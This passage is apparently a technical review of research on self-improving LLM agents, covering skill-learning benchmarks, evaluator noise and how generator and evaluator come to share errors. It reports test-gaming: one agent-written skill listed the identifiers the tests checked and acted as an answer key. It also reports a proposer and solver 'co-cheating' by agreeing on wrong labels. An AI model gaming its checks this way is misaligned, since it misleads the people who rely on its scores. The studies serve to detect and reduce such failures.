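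For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 70 of them, the right answer is its most common one, given 40% of the time. On the other 30, the right answer is its second most common, given 35% of the time. The model's accuracy on a single attempt is 38.5%, but with enough attempts it would solve every question at least once. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its single-attempt accuracy rises to 70%, but it can no longer solve the other 30 questions, however many times it tries.

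Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran several rounds of self-improvement on school mathematics problems. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. Some of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the format the benchmark required, rather than from better reasoning.

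A vote among the model's answers works in a similar way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that on three test sets the majority answer was right more often than a single answer, so the vote could serve as a training signal. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) analysed an idealised loop in which a vote supplies the pseudo-labels and each update keeps the model near its starting point. Under the paper's assumptions, single-attempt accuracy moves towards the accuracy of the original model's majority vote, but a question whose most common answer was wrong at the start stays wrong.

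That result does not set a limit for every voting loop, because larger updates could change which answer is most common. Growing confidence also does not show that a loop has passed the limit. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models progress as falling uncertainty in the solver's responses and in the ones the verifier selects. On that measure alone, a model that became certain of its mistakes would also seem to improve.

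### The variance inequality

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, offers a more general condition for improvement. The model divides a loop into a generator that produces candidates, a verifier that scores them (the evaluator), and an updater that changes the agent. The updater takes a small step in a direction ĝ, which Chojecki splits into four parts:

ĝ = ρg* + ξ<sub>G</sub> + ξ<sub>V</sub> + b

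- **g\*** is the direction that would raise the agent's true score fastest.
- **ρ** measures how far the evaluator's scores point the update in that direction. At 1, the useful part of the update is the whole of g\*, and at 0 there is no useful part.
- **ξ<sub>G</sub>** is random error from the generator's limited sample of candidates, with variance σ<sub>G</sub>².
- **ξ<sub>V</sub>** is random error from the evaluator's scores, with variance σ<sub>V</sub>².
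- **b** is systematic error, which the theorem treats as negligible.

Two further symbols describe the step. η is its size, and L is a limit on the curvature of the true score, or how quickly the best direction can change as the agent moves. The expected gain is positive if

ρ‖g\*‖² > (ηL/2)(ρ²‖g\*‖² + σ<sub>G</sub>² + σ<sub>V</sub>²)

where ‖g\*‖² is the squared length of g\*. The left side represents the progress from moving in a useful direction. The right side is the most that curvature can take back, and it grows with noise because random errors make the step longer without making it more useful.

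For example, let ‖g\*‖² and L both be 1, ρ be 0.5, σ<sub>G</sub>² be 4 and η be 0.1. If the evaluator's variance is 4, the right side is 0.41, which is below 0.5, so the loop should gain on average. If the variance is 8, the right side is 0.61 and a gain is no longer guaranteed. Reducing η to 0.08 lowers the right side to 0.49, which restores the guarantee. An oracle with no variance would allow η to be as high as 0.24, about twice the limit for an evaluator with a variance of 4.

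A less noisy evaluator allows larger steps and faster progress. Averaging M judges can reduce the noise, dividing the evaluator's variance by M if their errors are independent. Judges that make the same mistakes would not give this benefit.

Chojecki's practical advice is to "strengthen the verifier, not the generator". In the inequality, the variances of the two have the same effect, so the advice depends on a separate judgment that verifier noise is usually easier to reduce, for instance by running code or consulting more judges.

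The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that fails it may still improve. It also assumes that the true score changes smoothly and that steps are small enough for the approximation to hold. These assumptions suit gradual changes to weights better than edits to a skill file, where deleting one line can break the whole procedure.

Treating b as negligible is a larger limitation, because a systematic error pushes every update in the same direction and smaller steps do not remove it. When b is negligible, any evaluator with a positive ρ can produce gains if the steps are small enough. This is similar to Rad and colleagues' finding that noise slows learning without changing its result.

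The inequality is a mathematical result, not an experimental finding about real loops. It would also be hard to apply directly, because estimating g\* requires a reliable measure of the true score, which a loop without an oracle lacks.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher test score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves more often what it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is q, the chance of at least one success is

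1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt (pass@1) from 1% to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. A large rise in pass@256 would be better evidence that the model can reach new solutions.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The training used trusted answers or tests, so a poor evaluator was not the main explanation for any limits. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B model given 128 attempts per problem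 solved about 9% more problems before training than after it.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original models were already likely to produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that this kind of training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, widened that range.

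A model can sometimes pass this test by lucky guessing. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition used in many of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems it had solved. On AIME, they found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. Guessing is also much less likely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass every test case.

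Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same convergence on 120 AIME problems, but their further experiments make it harder to interpret. They built a hybrid in which the original 4B model wrote the text, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of tokens.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
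|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

In the main experiment, the few borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Sharpening the original model towards its own most probable responses recovered none of the gain on AIME and only 18% to 27% on an easier benchmark. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that could not be identified from the original model's confidence, which makes sense because training rewarded correct answers rather than probable ones.

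The hybrid beats the trained model at 256 attempts, which suggests that these choices can help without the usual loss of variety. Its lead over the original model is less certain because the margin of error includes zero. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model can produce, so the result does not prove that training created new solutions.

Other researchers argue that the early experiments stopped too soon or measured the wrong thing. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes such training as longer and carefully controlled. It also cites studies that found improvement when they assessed the reasoning as well as the final answer. The evidence that base models catch up therefore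 applies to common training methods, not to reinforcement learning in general.

Cai and colleagues' experiments show both the usual limit and a way past it. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. Models learn least from problems just beyond their reach, because they get no training signal when every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems near that limit, trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the original models. The method also changed which problems the models practised on, so this comparison does not isolate the teacher's effect.

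Theory supports a strict limit only in the extreme case where a correct way of answering starts with zero probability. In Rad and colleagues' equations, it can then never appear. Language models rarely give a usable answer exactly zero probability, but an answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in eight attempts. The equations also treat each question separately, but practice on one task can make success on another more likely, as Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics from coding tasks suggest. Practice on easier problems might therefore enable a model to solve a hard one that it had never solved by chance.

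Greater reliability is often valuable in practice, even if the agent gains no new ability. An agent doing live work often gets one attempt, and a success among 256 attempts is useful only if something can identify it.

### Closed loops and outside information

A loop is most likely to exceed what the model already knows when it takes in information from outside. In a closed loop, the model or copies of it supply the tasks, the answers and the judgments. R-Zero is close to this. Closed loops can make the model's knowledge more accessible and perhaps combine it in new ways, but they provide no independent way to check whether a confident belief is false.

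Some loops are only partly closed. Deng and colleagues took pseudo-labels from a vote over the solver's own answers, but found that the solver improved further when Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the original open model, wrote and revised the tasks. Better questions from outside can therefore help even when the labels don't come from outside.

Running code provides more reliable information, because the result can contradict what every copy of the model predicts. Human examples are not essential. Chojecki points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved at Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who won each game, which gave AlphaZero a reliable way to test every strategy it tried, even though the rules don't explain how to play well.

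A verdict helps only if the generator can produce candidates worth testing. Suppose a shop's script needs a supplier's four-digit account code. A pass-or-fail test could confirm the right code, but an agent guessing at random would need about 5,000 attempts on average. With a document containing the code, the agent could look it up instead. OpenSkill searches for missing facts for this reason.

Retrieved documents can also help a model use knowledge it recognises but cannot produce. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, a model could often recognise the right cure before it could name it. In a closed loop, the model would have to generate that name itself, whereas a search could supply it for the model to judge.

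## How can one tell whether an acquired skill helps?

An agent that loads the shop's cleaning skill and gets April's export right might have got it right without the skill. Researchers therefore use paired evaluation, in which they run the same task with and without the skill, keep everything else the same, and compare the pass rates.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, turned this comparison into the benchmark on which CoEvoSkills, OpenSkill and MUSE-Autoskill all report results. Its current version has 87 tasks in eight fields, ranging from repairing software to filling in court forms. Each task has written instructions, one or more human-written skills, a fixed set of tests, and a container, which is a sealed environment with the files and software that the task needs. The agent works in a fresh container with the skills either present or absent. The tests are programs,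 so no model's opinion affects the score. If s<sub>t</sub> is the share of runs that pass task t, the effect of the skills is

Δ = (1/87) Σ<sub>t</sub> (s<sub>t</sub> with skills − s<sub>t</sub> without skills)

A skill that contained the answer would do very well in this comparison, so the benchmark forbids skills from including a task's file names, constants, expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve it. An automated agent checks each submission for these leaks before people review it. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent being tested has to find the right one itself.

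### What human-written skills add

Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and ran every task three times in each condition. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1.

Some of the largest gains came on tasks with a standard method that the agents did not use on their own. One task was to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with a skill that specified the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for it.

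However, the skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some of these skills prescribed a heavier procedure than the task needed. Others steered the agent away from a better approach of its own, or towards a tool that it could not debug.

The average gain probably overstates what skills add to ordinary work. The benchmark includes only tasks that are much easier with skills, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. On their 12-point scale, the benchmark's skills average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for skills in general circulation. Skills also give the agent more text to read, and the experiment has no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

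A skill's effect also depends on whether the agent opens it. In Google's own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a skill in 90% of runs and gained 24.8 points. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, it opened one in only 54% of runs and gained 19.0 points. The pass rate alone does not show whether a skill was bad or the agent never read it.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could replace the human-written skills with their own. In one session, an agent received the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, but not the human-written skills, and had to write skills without solving the task. In a new session, an agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

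| Skills available | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% |
| Written by the agent | 34.9% | 35.5% | 24.5% |
| Written by people | 61.2% | 66.5% | 60.8% |

In all three configurations, agents scored lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points. A few runs with self-written skills are missing, but even if all of them had passed, the scores would have risen by at most about one point in the first two configurations and three in the last, which is too little to explain the losses.

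The researchers read a small number of runs with extreme results to find out what caused them. In 10 of 12 such runs on Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. On Claude Code, writing a skill sometimes kept the agent from completing the task. In one task, which was to convert a 3D model to another format, the agent made a correct file in the first session but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended before the second session produced anything.

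Other skills stated errors as fact. For a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent's skill said that the measurements were in millimetres and supplied a script that converted them. In both audited runs, the agent used the script without question and gave a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. But ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the tests to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the failure was partly due to the tests.

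The clearest success was no better as evidence that the agent could write useful skills. In a task about a web page whose layout jumped around, every run with the self-written skill passed and every run with the human-written one failed. But the agent had written its skill inside the container that the tests would later examine. The skill named the faulty components and listed every identifier that the tests checked, so it was an answer key for that one page.

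The audit does not explain all of the loss. An agent that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent with none, yet Codex and Gemini CLI each lost more than 11 points. The audited runs may also differ from ordinary ones, because the researchers picked extreme cases.

An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, reported a smaller loss of 1.3 points. That experiment covered five configurations with older models, and the agent was only asked to write down useful procedures before starting the task. The models, tasks and experimental procedure have all changed since, so the larger loss in the later version does not mean that newer models write worse skills.

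### Why loops with an evaluator report large gains

Skills from CoEvoSkills, by contrast, raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate by 40.5 points, but they were written under different conditions. The agents in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills once, with no chance to practise the task and no feedback. The CoEvoSkills generator practised repeatedly, received a diagnosis after each failure, and was told up to five times whether it had passed the tests that would later score it. When Zhang and colleagues had the same model write skills in one pass, its pass rate hardly changed, so the two papers broadly agree where their conditions are similar.

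Neither paper runs a comparison in which the loop, a human author, and an agent that writes its skills in one pass all receive the same documents, attempts and verdicts, and their skills are then scored on new tasks of the same kind.

New tasks matter here because feedback from the final tests can produce a high score without producing a skill. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark. With five attempts and a trusted verdict on each, it would solve a given task at least once with probability

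1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.83

A file that recorded the first answer to pass would score 83% in fresh runs on the same tasks but would be useless on any others. CoEvoSkills did much more than record answers, but a score on the practice tasks doesn't measure how much of its skills would carry over to other tasks.

*SkillHEX* (2026) makes part of the comparison fairer by giving the same first draft to CoEvoSkills and the other loops it tests. It also keeps the model, harness, container and tests the same. Apart from chance, any difference in the final scores should then come from how each loop revises its skills.

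### Why scores from different papers do not form a ranking

Three papers have tested Claude Opus 4.6 on versions of SkillsBench:

| Source | No skill | Skills written in one pass | Human-written skills | The paper's own loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, February version | 30.6% | 32.0% | 44.5% | None |
| Zhang and colleagues (CoEvoSkills) | 30.6% | 32.0% | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Yan and colleagues (OpenSkill) | 25.5% | 23.9% | 44.5% | 43.6% |

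Without any skill, the same model scored 30.6% in the CoEvoSkills paper and 25.5% in the OpenSkill paper. Its scores with human-written skills also differ by nine points between the two papers. Something other than the loops must therefore have affected the scores, and ranking CoEvoSkills above OpenSkill because it scored 71.1% rather than 43.6% would credit CoEvoSkills with that effect.

Comparing each paper's gain over its own baseline is better but still unreliable. Writing skills in one pass lowered GPT-5.2's pass rate by 5.6 points in the February version of *SkillsBench* but raised it by 7.2 points in the OpenSkill paper, even though the model and benchmark were nominally the same.

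The benchmark has also changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the 87 current tasks come from an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 now have different instructions, skills or containers. It therefore runs every method it compares on the same 87 tasks. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) likewise tests OpenSkill, the human-written skills and the agent with no skill on one set of tasks.

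### The best of twenty equal skills

A loop that writes many skills and keeps the one with the highest score introduces another error. Suppose it writes 20 skills that are equally good, each with a true pass rate of 50%, and tries each one on 50 tasks. If every attempt is like an independent coin toss, chance typically moves a score by about seven points in either direction:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

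This is the standard error. The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate:

0.50 + 1.87 × 0.071 = 0.63

The loop would therefore report a best skill with a pass rate of about 63%, although no skill is better than any other. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them scores 60% or more. The error grows with the number of skills and shrinks with the number of tasks, as these average best scores show:

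| Equally good skills | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 56% |

If the skills do differ in quality, choosing the highest scorer still makes sense, but its score will usually be too high. A final test on tasks that weren't used to choose it corrects this. In the example, the winner would average 50% on such a test. EvoSkill selected its skills using only 17 validation questions, which gives a standard error of about 12 points, so it needed a separate test set.

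A final test gives an unbiased score only once. If the developer revises the skill after a disappointing result and tests it on the same tasks again, those tasks have become part of the selection process.

### A library tested on new tasks

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole library on tasks that the system had not practised. The system works with SUMO, a road traffic simulator. One agent proposes a task that would fill a gap in the library, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result. The loop then stores what it learned as skills or as pages of facts about SUMO. In about 80 hours, running mainly on Claude Opus 5, the loop expanded the library from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages.

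For the test, the researchers froze the library and gave other models two sets of 40 tasks. Each model attempted the tasks with the full system and with plain Claude Code:

| Model | First set, plain → full system | Harder set, plain → full system |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34 → 38 | 19 → 27 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 13 → 23 | 0 → 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | One task fewer | No change |

The library did not help GLM-5.2 solve more tasks, but it cut the median time on the first set by about half. Liu and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they follow long instructions and act on what they retrieve, but did not test this explanation.

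The easiest tasks provide little evidence of transfer. One requires a single four-way intersection, which the library already has a skill for creating. The hardest tasks are better evidence. In the more difficult half of the second set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 16 of 20 tasks with the full system and 10 without it.

In a paired test, the evidence comes from the tasks whose result changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved four more tasks with the library on the first set. Even if no task changed from solved to unsolved, all four changes would favour the library by chance one time in 16. The net gain of eight on the harder set is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on how many tasks the model lost. If it gained eight and lost none, the probability of that result by chance would be one in 256. If it gained 12 and lost four, the probability of a result at least that favourable would be about one in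 26.

Part of the improvement came from the system around the library, which lets the agent try again after the checker finds a fault. Liu and colleagues measured this on the first set by removing the stored material:

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
| System with an empty library | 34 | 16 |
| With fact pages only | 35 | 19 |
| With skills only | 37 | 20 |
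| With both | 38 | 23 |

Three of Qwen3.7-Max's ten extra tasks therefore came from retries and checking, not from anything the loop had learned. The skills alone added three tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four for Qwen3.7-Max.

The full system usually cost more to run. On the harder set, the total cost with DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from $157 to $203, but the cost per solved task fell from about $8.30 to $7.50. These figures exclude the cost of building the library.

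Claude Opus 5 judged the results and also did most of the work on the library. It reran the simulations and checked the numbers, which limits how far it could favour its own work, but it might still accept a mistaken assumption that it had itself written into the library. GLM-5.2 acted as a second judge on the harder set and scored partial success from 0 to 1. It also gave the full system higher average scores, 0.94 against 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.73 against 0.67 for Qwen3.7-Max.

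### Comparing ways of writing skills

*SimSkill* tested one loop. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SkillGenBench to compare several methods, separating writing a skill from using it. Six models used five methods to write skills from either a code repository or a set of long documents. The same agent, running on MiniMax-2.5, then used every skill, so differences between agents could not affect the results. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts passed.

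| Method | Code repositories | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 13.8% | 23.4% |
| Plain prompt | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| EvoSkill | 10.8% | 23.2% |
| SkillNet | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Anthropic's skill-creator | 12.2% | 22.9% |
| Skill Seekers | 14.4% | 25.0% |

On average, only Skill Seekers, a tool that converts documentation and code into skills, beat the agent with no skill. Its lead is about one task in each column. The margin of error for each combination of method and model is about five points either way, so the experiment does not establish that any method is best, or that Skill Seekers helps.

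Despite the low scores, an agent could pass these tasks with a good enough skill. Before accepting a task, the researchers wrote a reference skill, refined it against test results, and confirmed that an agent could pass with it. The five methods never saw test results. EvoSkill, for example, worked without the known answers that guided it in its own paper. This fits the contrast between *SkillsBench* and CoEvoSkills, which also seemed to come from feedback on attempts.

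Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds may hide some of a skill's benefits. A skill that raised an agent's success rate on a single attempt from 50% to 80% would raise its score under this rule only from 88% to 99%.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the skill files on features such as clear instructions, listed software requirements and links to the source material. SkillNet had the highest overall score of the five methods, 59.1 out of 100, but did slightly worse than no skill. Skill Seekers had the lowest score, 44.6. In another experiment, on code repositories, methods that had to write their skills before seeing any task generally did worse than methods that saw the task first, and sometimes worse than no skill.

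### What a sound test needs

Suppose the shop has 24 monthly exports and wants to know whether a loop has learned to clean them. The shop could let the loop practise on 12, use four to choose between versions of the skill, and keep eight for a single final test. Following the rules of *SkillsBench*, someone should check before the final test that the skill contains no row counts, order numbers or file names from particular months.

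Each of the eight exports needs several runs with the skill and several without it, because the result of a single run can be luck. Lin and colleagues used five runs, each in a separate container. But five runs on eight exports produce 40 results that cover only eight months, so they measure the agent's reliability on those months better than its likely performance next year. If the shop can do only 40 runs with the skill, it would learn more about future exports by running 20 exports twice each, if it has that many to spare.

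The agent without the skill should have the same model, harness, time limit and number of attempts as the agent with it. If the skill comes with a checker and retries, the agent without it should have them too, as in the *SimSkill* comparison with an empty library. The shop should also count the cost of learning the skill. If learning costs $60 and the skill saves $2 per export, the shop needs 30 exports to recover the money, which takes two and a half years at one export a month.

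Tests of transfer have to match the intended use. A skill that works with six models on one export may fail on the next, and one that works on every export from this shop may fail on another shop's. The GLM-5.2 result is a reason to test the skill with the model that will use it, even if other models have benefited.

The test should also include jobs the agent could already do and jobs for which the skill is irrelevant. *SkillsBench* gives each task only its own skills, so it cannot show whether a skill interferes with unrelated work. For example, the shop's agent might open the order-cleaning skill when cleaning a customer list, and delete people who share a name and address. Changes to the weights can do similar harm even if the agent opens no file. In *SkillCore*, training on edited sessions made both models less likely to call skills they still needed.

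An average can hide such losses. On 100 jobs, a skill that fixes 12 and breaks 7 raises the pass rate by 5 percentage points, and so does one that fixes 5 and breaks none. The shop would probably prefer the second skill, but it can only tell them apart if the test results include the number of jobs that went from pass to fail.

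## Why do generator and evaluator come to share errors, and what prevents it?

The shop can test a finished skill on exports that the loop never saw, but during learning the loop can measure progress only with its evaluator. If the generator and evaluator begin to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, and a loop that rewards agreement will count this as progress.

Selection partly explains why generator and evaluator come to share errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and its evaluator can detect 80 of them. A loop that learns from the evaluator's rejections might eventually remove all 80. The evaluator would then accept everything the agent produced, including the 20 errors it can't detect. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes self-improving loops as removing the errors a verifier can detect and keeping the rest. Training can also create new shared errors, as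 an audit of a loop called Dr. Zero found.

### How Dr. Zero can reward a shared mistake

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, trained agents to answer factual questions with a search engine, without any human-written questions or answers. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model. The proposer reads a source document, searches for related facts, and writes a question with an answer, which becomes the pseudo-label. The solver sees only the question, does its own searches and answers five times. It earns 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. If k of n answers match, the proposer earns

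r = (n − k)/(n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise

plus a reward for correct formatting. With five answers, one match earns 1, two earn 0.75 and four earn 0.25.

Suppose a document says that construction of a bridge began in 1923 and that the bridge opened in 1932. The proposer generates a question about when the bridge opened but records 1923 as the answer. If the solver answers 1932 in all five attempts, the proposer gets no reward for difficulty, and the solver learns nothing because all its attempts get the same reward. But if one attempt answers 1923, the proposer gets the full reward and the solver learns to prefer the wrong answer.

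Later, the proposer asks how old the bridge was in 1950 and records 27 years instead of 18. The solver is now more likely to give the same wrong answer. If it does, the question earns a reward it would not have earned from a solver with the right date, and the proposer learns to write more questions like it.

Yue, Upasani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loop's answers are wrong or ambiguous. They instruct the proposer to support every step with text it has read, and they withhold the difficulty reward when no attempt matches the proposed answer, but neither measure catches every error. The loop still scored close to Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-made questions and answers. Across seven benchmarks, a 3B model trained with the loop averaged 32.6%, compared with 32.7% for Search-R1, and a 7B model averaged 37.2%, compared with 38.4%.

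### What the audit found

In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reran Dr. Zero for three rounds with 4B and 9B models, saving the source documents, labels and answers. After training, GPT-6 Astra worked out a reference answer from each document and judged the saved labels and answers against it. Its verdicts were not used in training, and it left about 14% of cases undecided.

The audit reports five shares of the pairs formed by a label and one solver answer:

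- **Label truth** is the share with a correct label.
- **Solver truth** is the share with a correct answer.
- **Agreement** is the share in which label and answer match. The loop can measure only this one.
- **False agreement** is the share in which both give the same wrong answer, such as 1923 for the bridge.
- **Lost credit** is the share in which a correct answer, such as 1932, earns nothing because the label is wrong.

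A correct answer either matches a correct label or loses credit to a wrong one, so

agreement − solver truth = false agreement − lost credit

If false agreement and lost credit are equally common, the agreement rate matches the solver's true accuracy on average, even though some individual rewards are wrong. If false agreement is more common, the agreement rate overstates the solver's accuracy.

In round 1, false agreement was 0.4% of pairs for the 4B model and 0.3% for the 9B model. By round 3, it had risen to 6.1% and 8.8%, while lost credit had fallen to 2.0% and 2.5%. By then, the solver's answers matched the labels in 71.0% and 75.2% of pairs, but only 66.9% and 68.9% were correct. Chen and colleagues call this "co-cheating", without implying that the models intended it. Harder questions alone cannot explain the pattern, because they would produce more wrong answers but not more wrong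 answers that match the labels.

The published averages imply that about a quarter of the labels in round 3 were wrong, and that the 4B solver repeated the wrong label in roughly 24% of those cases and the 9B solver in roughly 33%. Average scores on seven search benchmarks still rose over three rounds of training, but only slightly, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the 4B model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the 9B model.

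### Why checking again with the same model helps little

One remedy is to check each label before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer every proposed question three times with the source document and three times without it. The loop accepted a question only if at least two answers agreed in each set and the two majority answers matched. It then used that answer as the label.

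False agreement fell only to 5.7% and 7.2%. Average benchmark scores were 0.7 and 0.8 points higher than Dr. Zero's, or about ten more correct answers out of 1,325 questions, while the computing budget rose by about 90%.

Repeated checks add little when they fail on the same cases. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own chance of passing a check. Suppose a tenth of a generator's errors pass a check 90% of the time and the rest pass 10% of the time. A single check then lets through 18% of errors. If three checks were independent, they would let through 0.18³, or 0.6%. In fact they let through

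0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 7.4%

Nearly all the surviving errors come from the tenth that the evaluator tends to miss. The paper therefore recommends measuring an evaluator on its generator's own errors, because one that catches random mistakes may still miss those the generator tends to make.

### CrossFit: a scorer that has not learned from the source

Chen and colleagues' main remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the proposer's questions. It divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on the questions from each. Each extra solver then scores new questions from the other group. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

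In the bridge example, the solver that scores a new question about the bridge has never trained on the wrong date. It may still get the date wrong for other reasons, but the proposer no longer benefits from an error that its earlier label introduced.

| Loop | False agreement, 4B / 9B | Average benchmark score, 4B / 9B | Added computing budget, 4B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 6.1% / 8.8% | 40.0% / 42.8% | None |
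| With repeated checking | 5.7% / 7.2% | 40.7% / 43.6% | 90% / 90% |
| With CrossFit | 3.0% / 3.7% | 48.8% / 51.2% | 72% / 79% |
| With both | 2.0% / 1.7% | 49.1% / 51.5% | 161% / 169% |

CrossFit raised the benchmark averages by 8.8 and 8.4 points over Dr. Zero, which is surprisingly large given that false agreement fell by only three to five points. Better labels may explain part of the gains. The share of correct labels rose from 74.7% to 81.9% for the 4B model and from 73.7% to 85.1% for the 9B model, presumably because the proposer stopped earning rewards for repeated mistakes.

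The live comparison cannot separate better scoring from better questions, because CrossFit changed both. Chen and colleagues therefore took 3,000 saved questions with their labels and changed only the training history of the solver that scored them:

| Solver that scores the saved questions | False agreement, 4B | False agreement, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero's own solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Separate solver, trained on the same sources | 6.4% | 8.7% |
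| Separate solver, trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solver, questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, documents split as in CrossFit | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate evaluator therefore gives little protection if it has learned from the same labels as the generator. Splitting the questions at random also does little, because two questions about the bridge can fall into different groups, and the solver that scores one may have learned the wrong date from the other. False agreement nearly disappeared only when all questions from a document stayed in the same group. Halving the extra solvers' training gave almost the same result, so additional training does not explain the benefit.

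The live loop's false agreement rates were still 3.0% and 3.7%. Chen and colleagues point out that the solvers share their original training, that different documents can repeat the same error, and that the proposer keeps adapting. They also warn that false agreement could fall simply because a loop rejects hard questions, so developers should check benchmark scores too.

### Running code does not correct a misread task

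Program execution does not always prevent shared errors. A Python interpreter learns nothing from the solver, but when the generator writes the program that produces the answer key, that program can contain the generator's errors.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested this by training a 4B model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote short task descriptions, each with a program to compute the answer, and practised predicting the answers from the descriptions. If the task is to count how many of the prices 4, 9 and 16 are at most 16, the right answer is 3, but the model's program and its solver both give 2.

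In the first round of one run, the program followed the misreading on all 431 tasks that the researchers could check. After three rounds, the model answered the affected cases correctly in at most 3% of test attempts. When a copy of the model from before it picked up the misreading wrote the programs instead, that figure was 23% to 58% across four runs. This is a best case, because the researchers knew which model was free of the error, while a developer would have to find an evaluator without knowing which errors it needed to avoid.

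Execution did correct errors about Python itself. The original model often predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55, when it rounds to 54. Training on real program outputs reduced such errors from about 61% of attempts to 4%. Execution could correct these errors because the program's output is the right answer, whereas the meaning of "at most" comes from the task description.

A correct answer key may also fail to correct the solver if the loop discards tasks the solver consistently gets wrong. The researchers had trained the same model to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number, and it did so on almost every attempt. The loop kept only tasks on which one to seven of eight attempts matched the key, so it discarded most of the tasks that could have corrected this error. In one run, six rounds reduced the misreading only from 100% to 96% of attempts.

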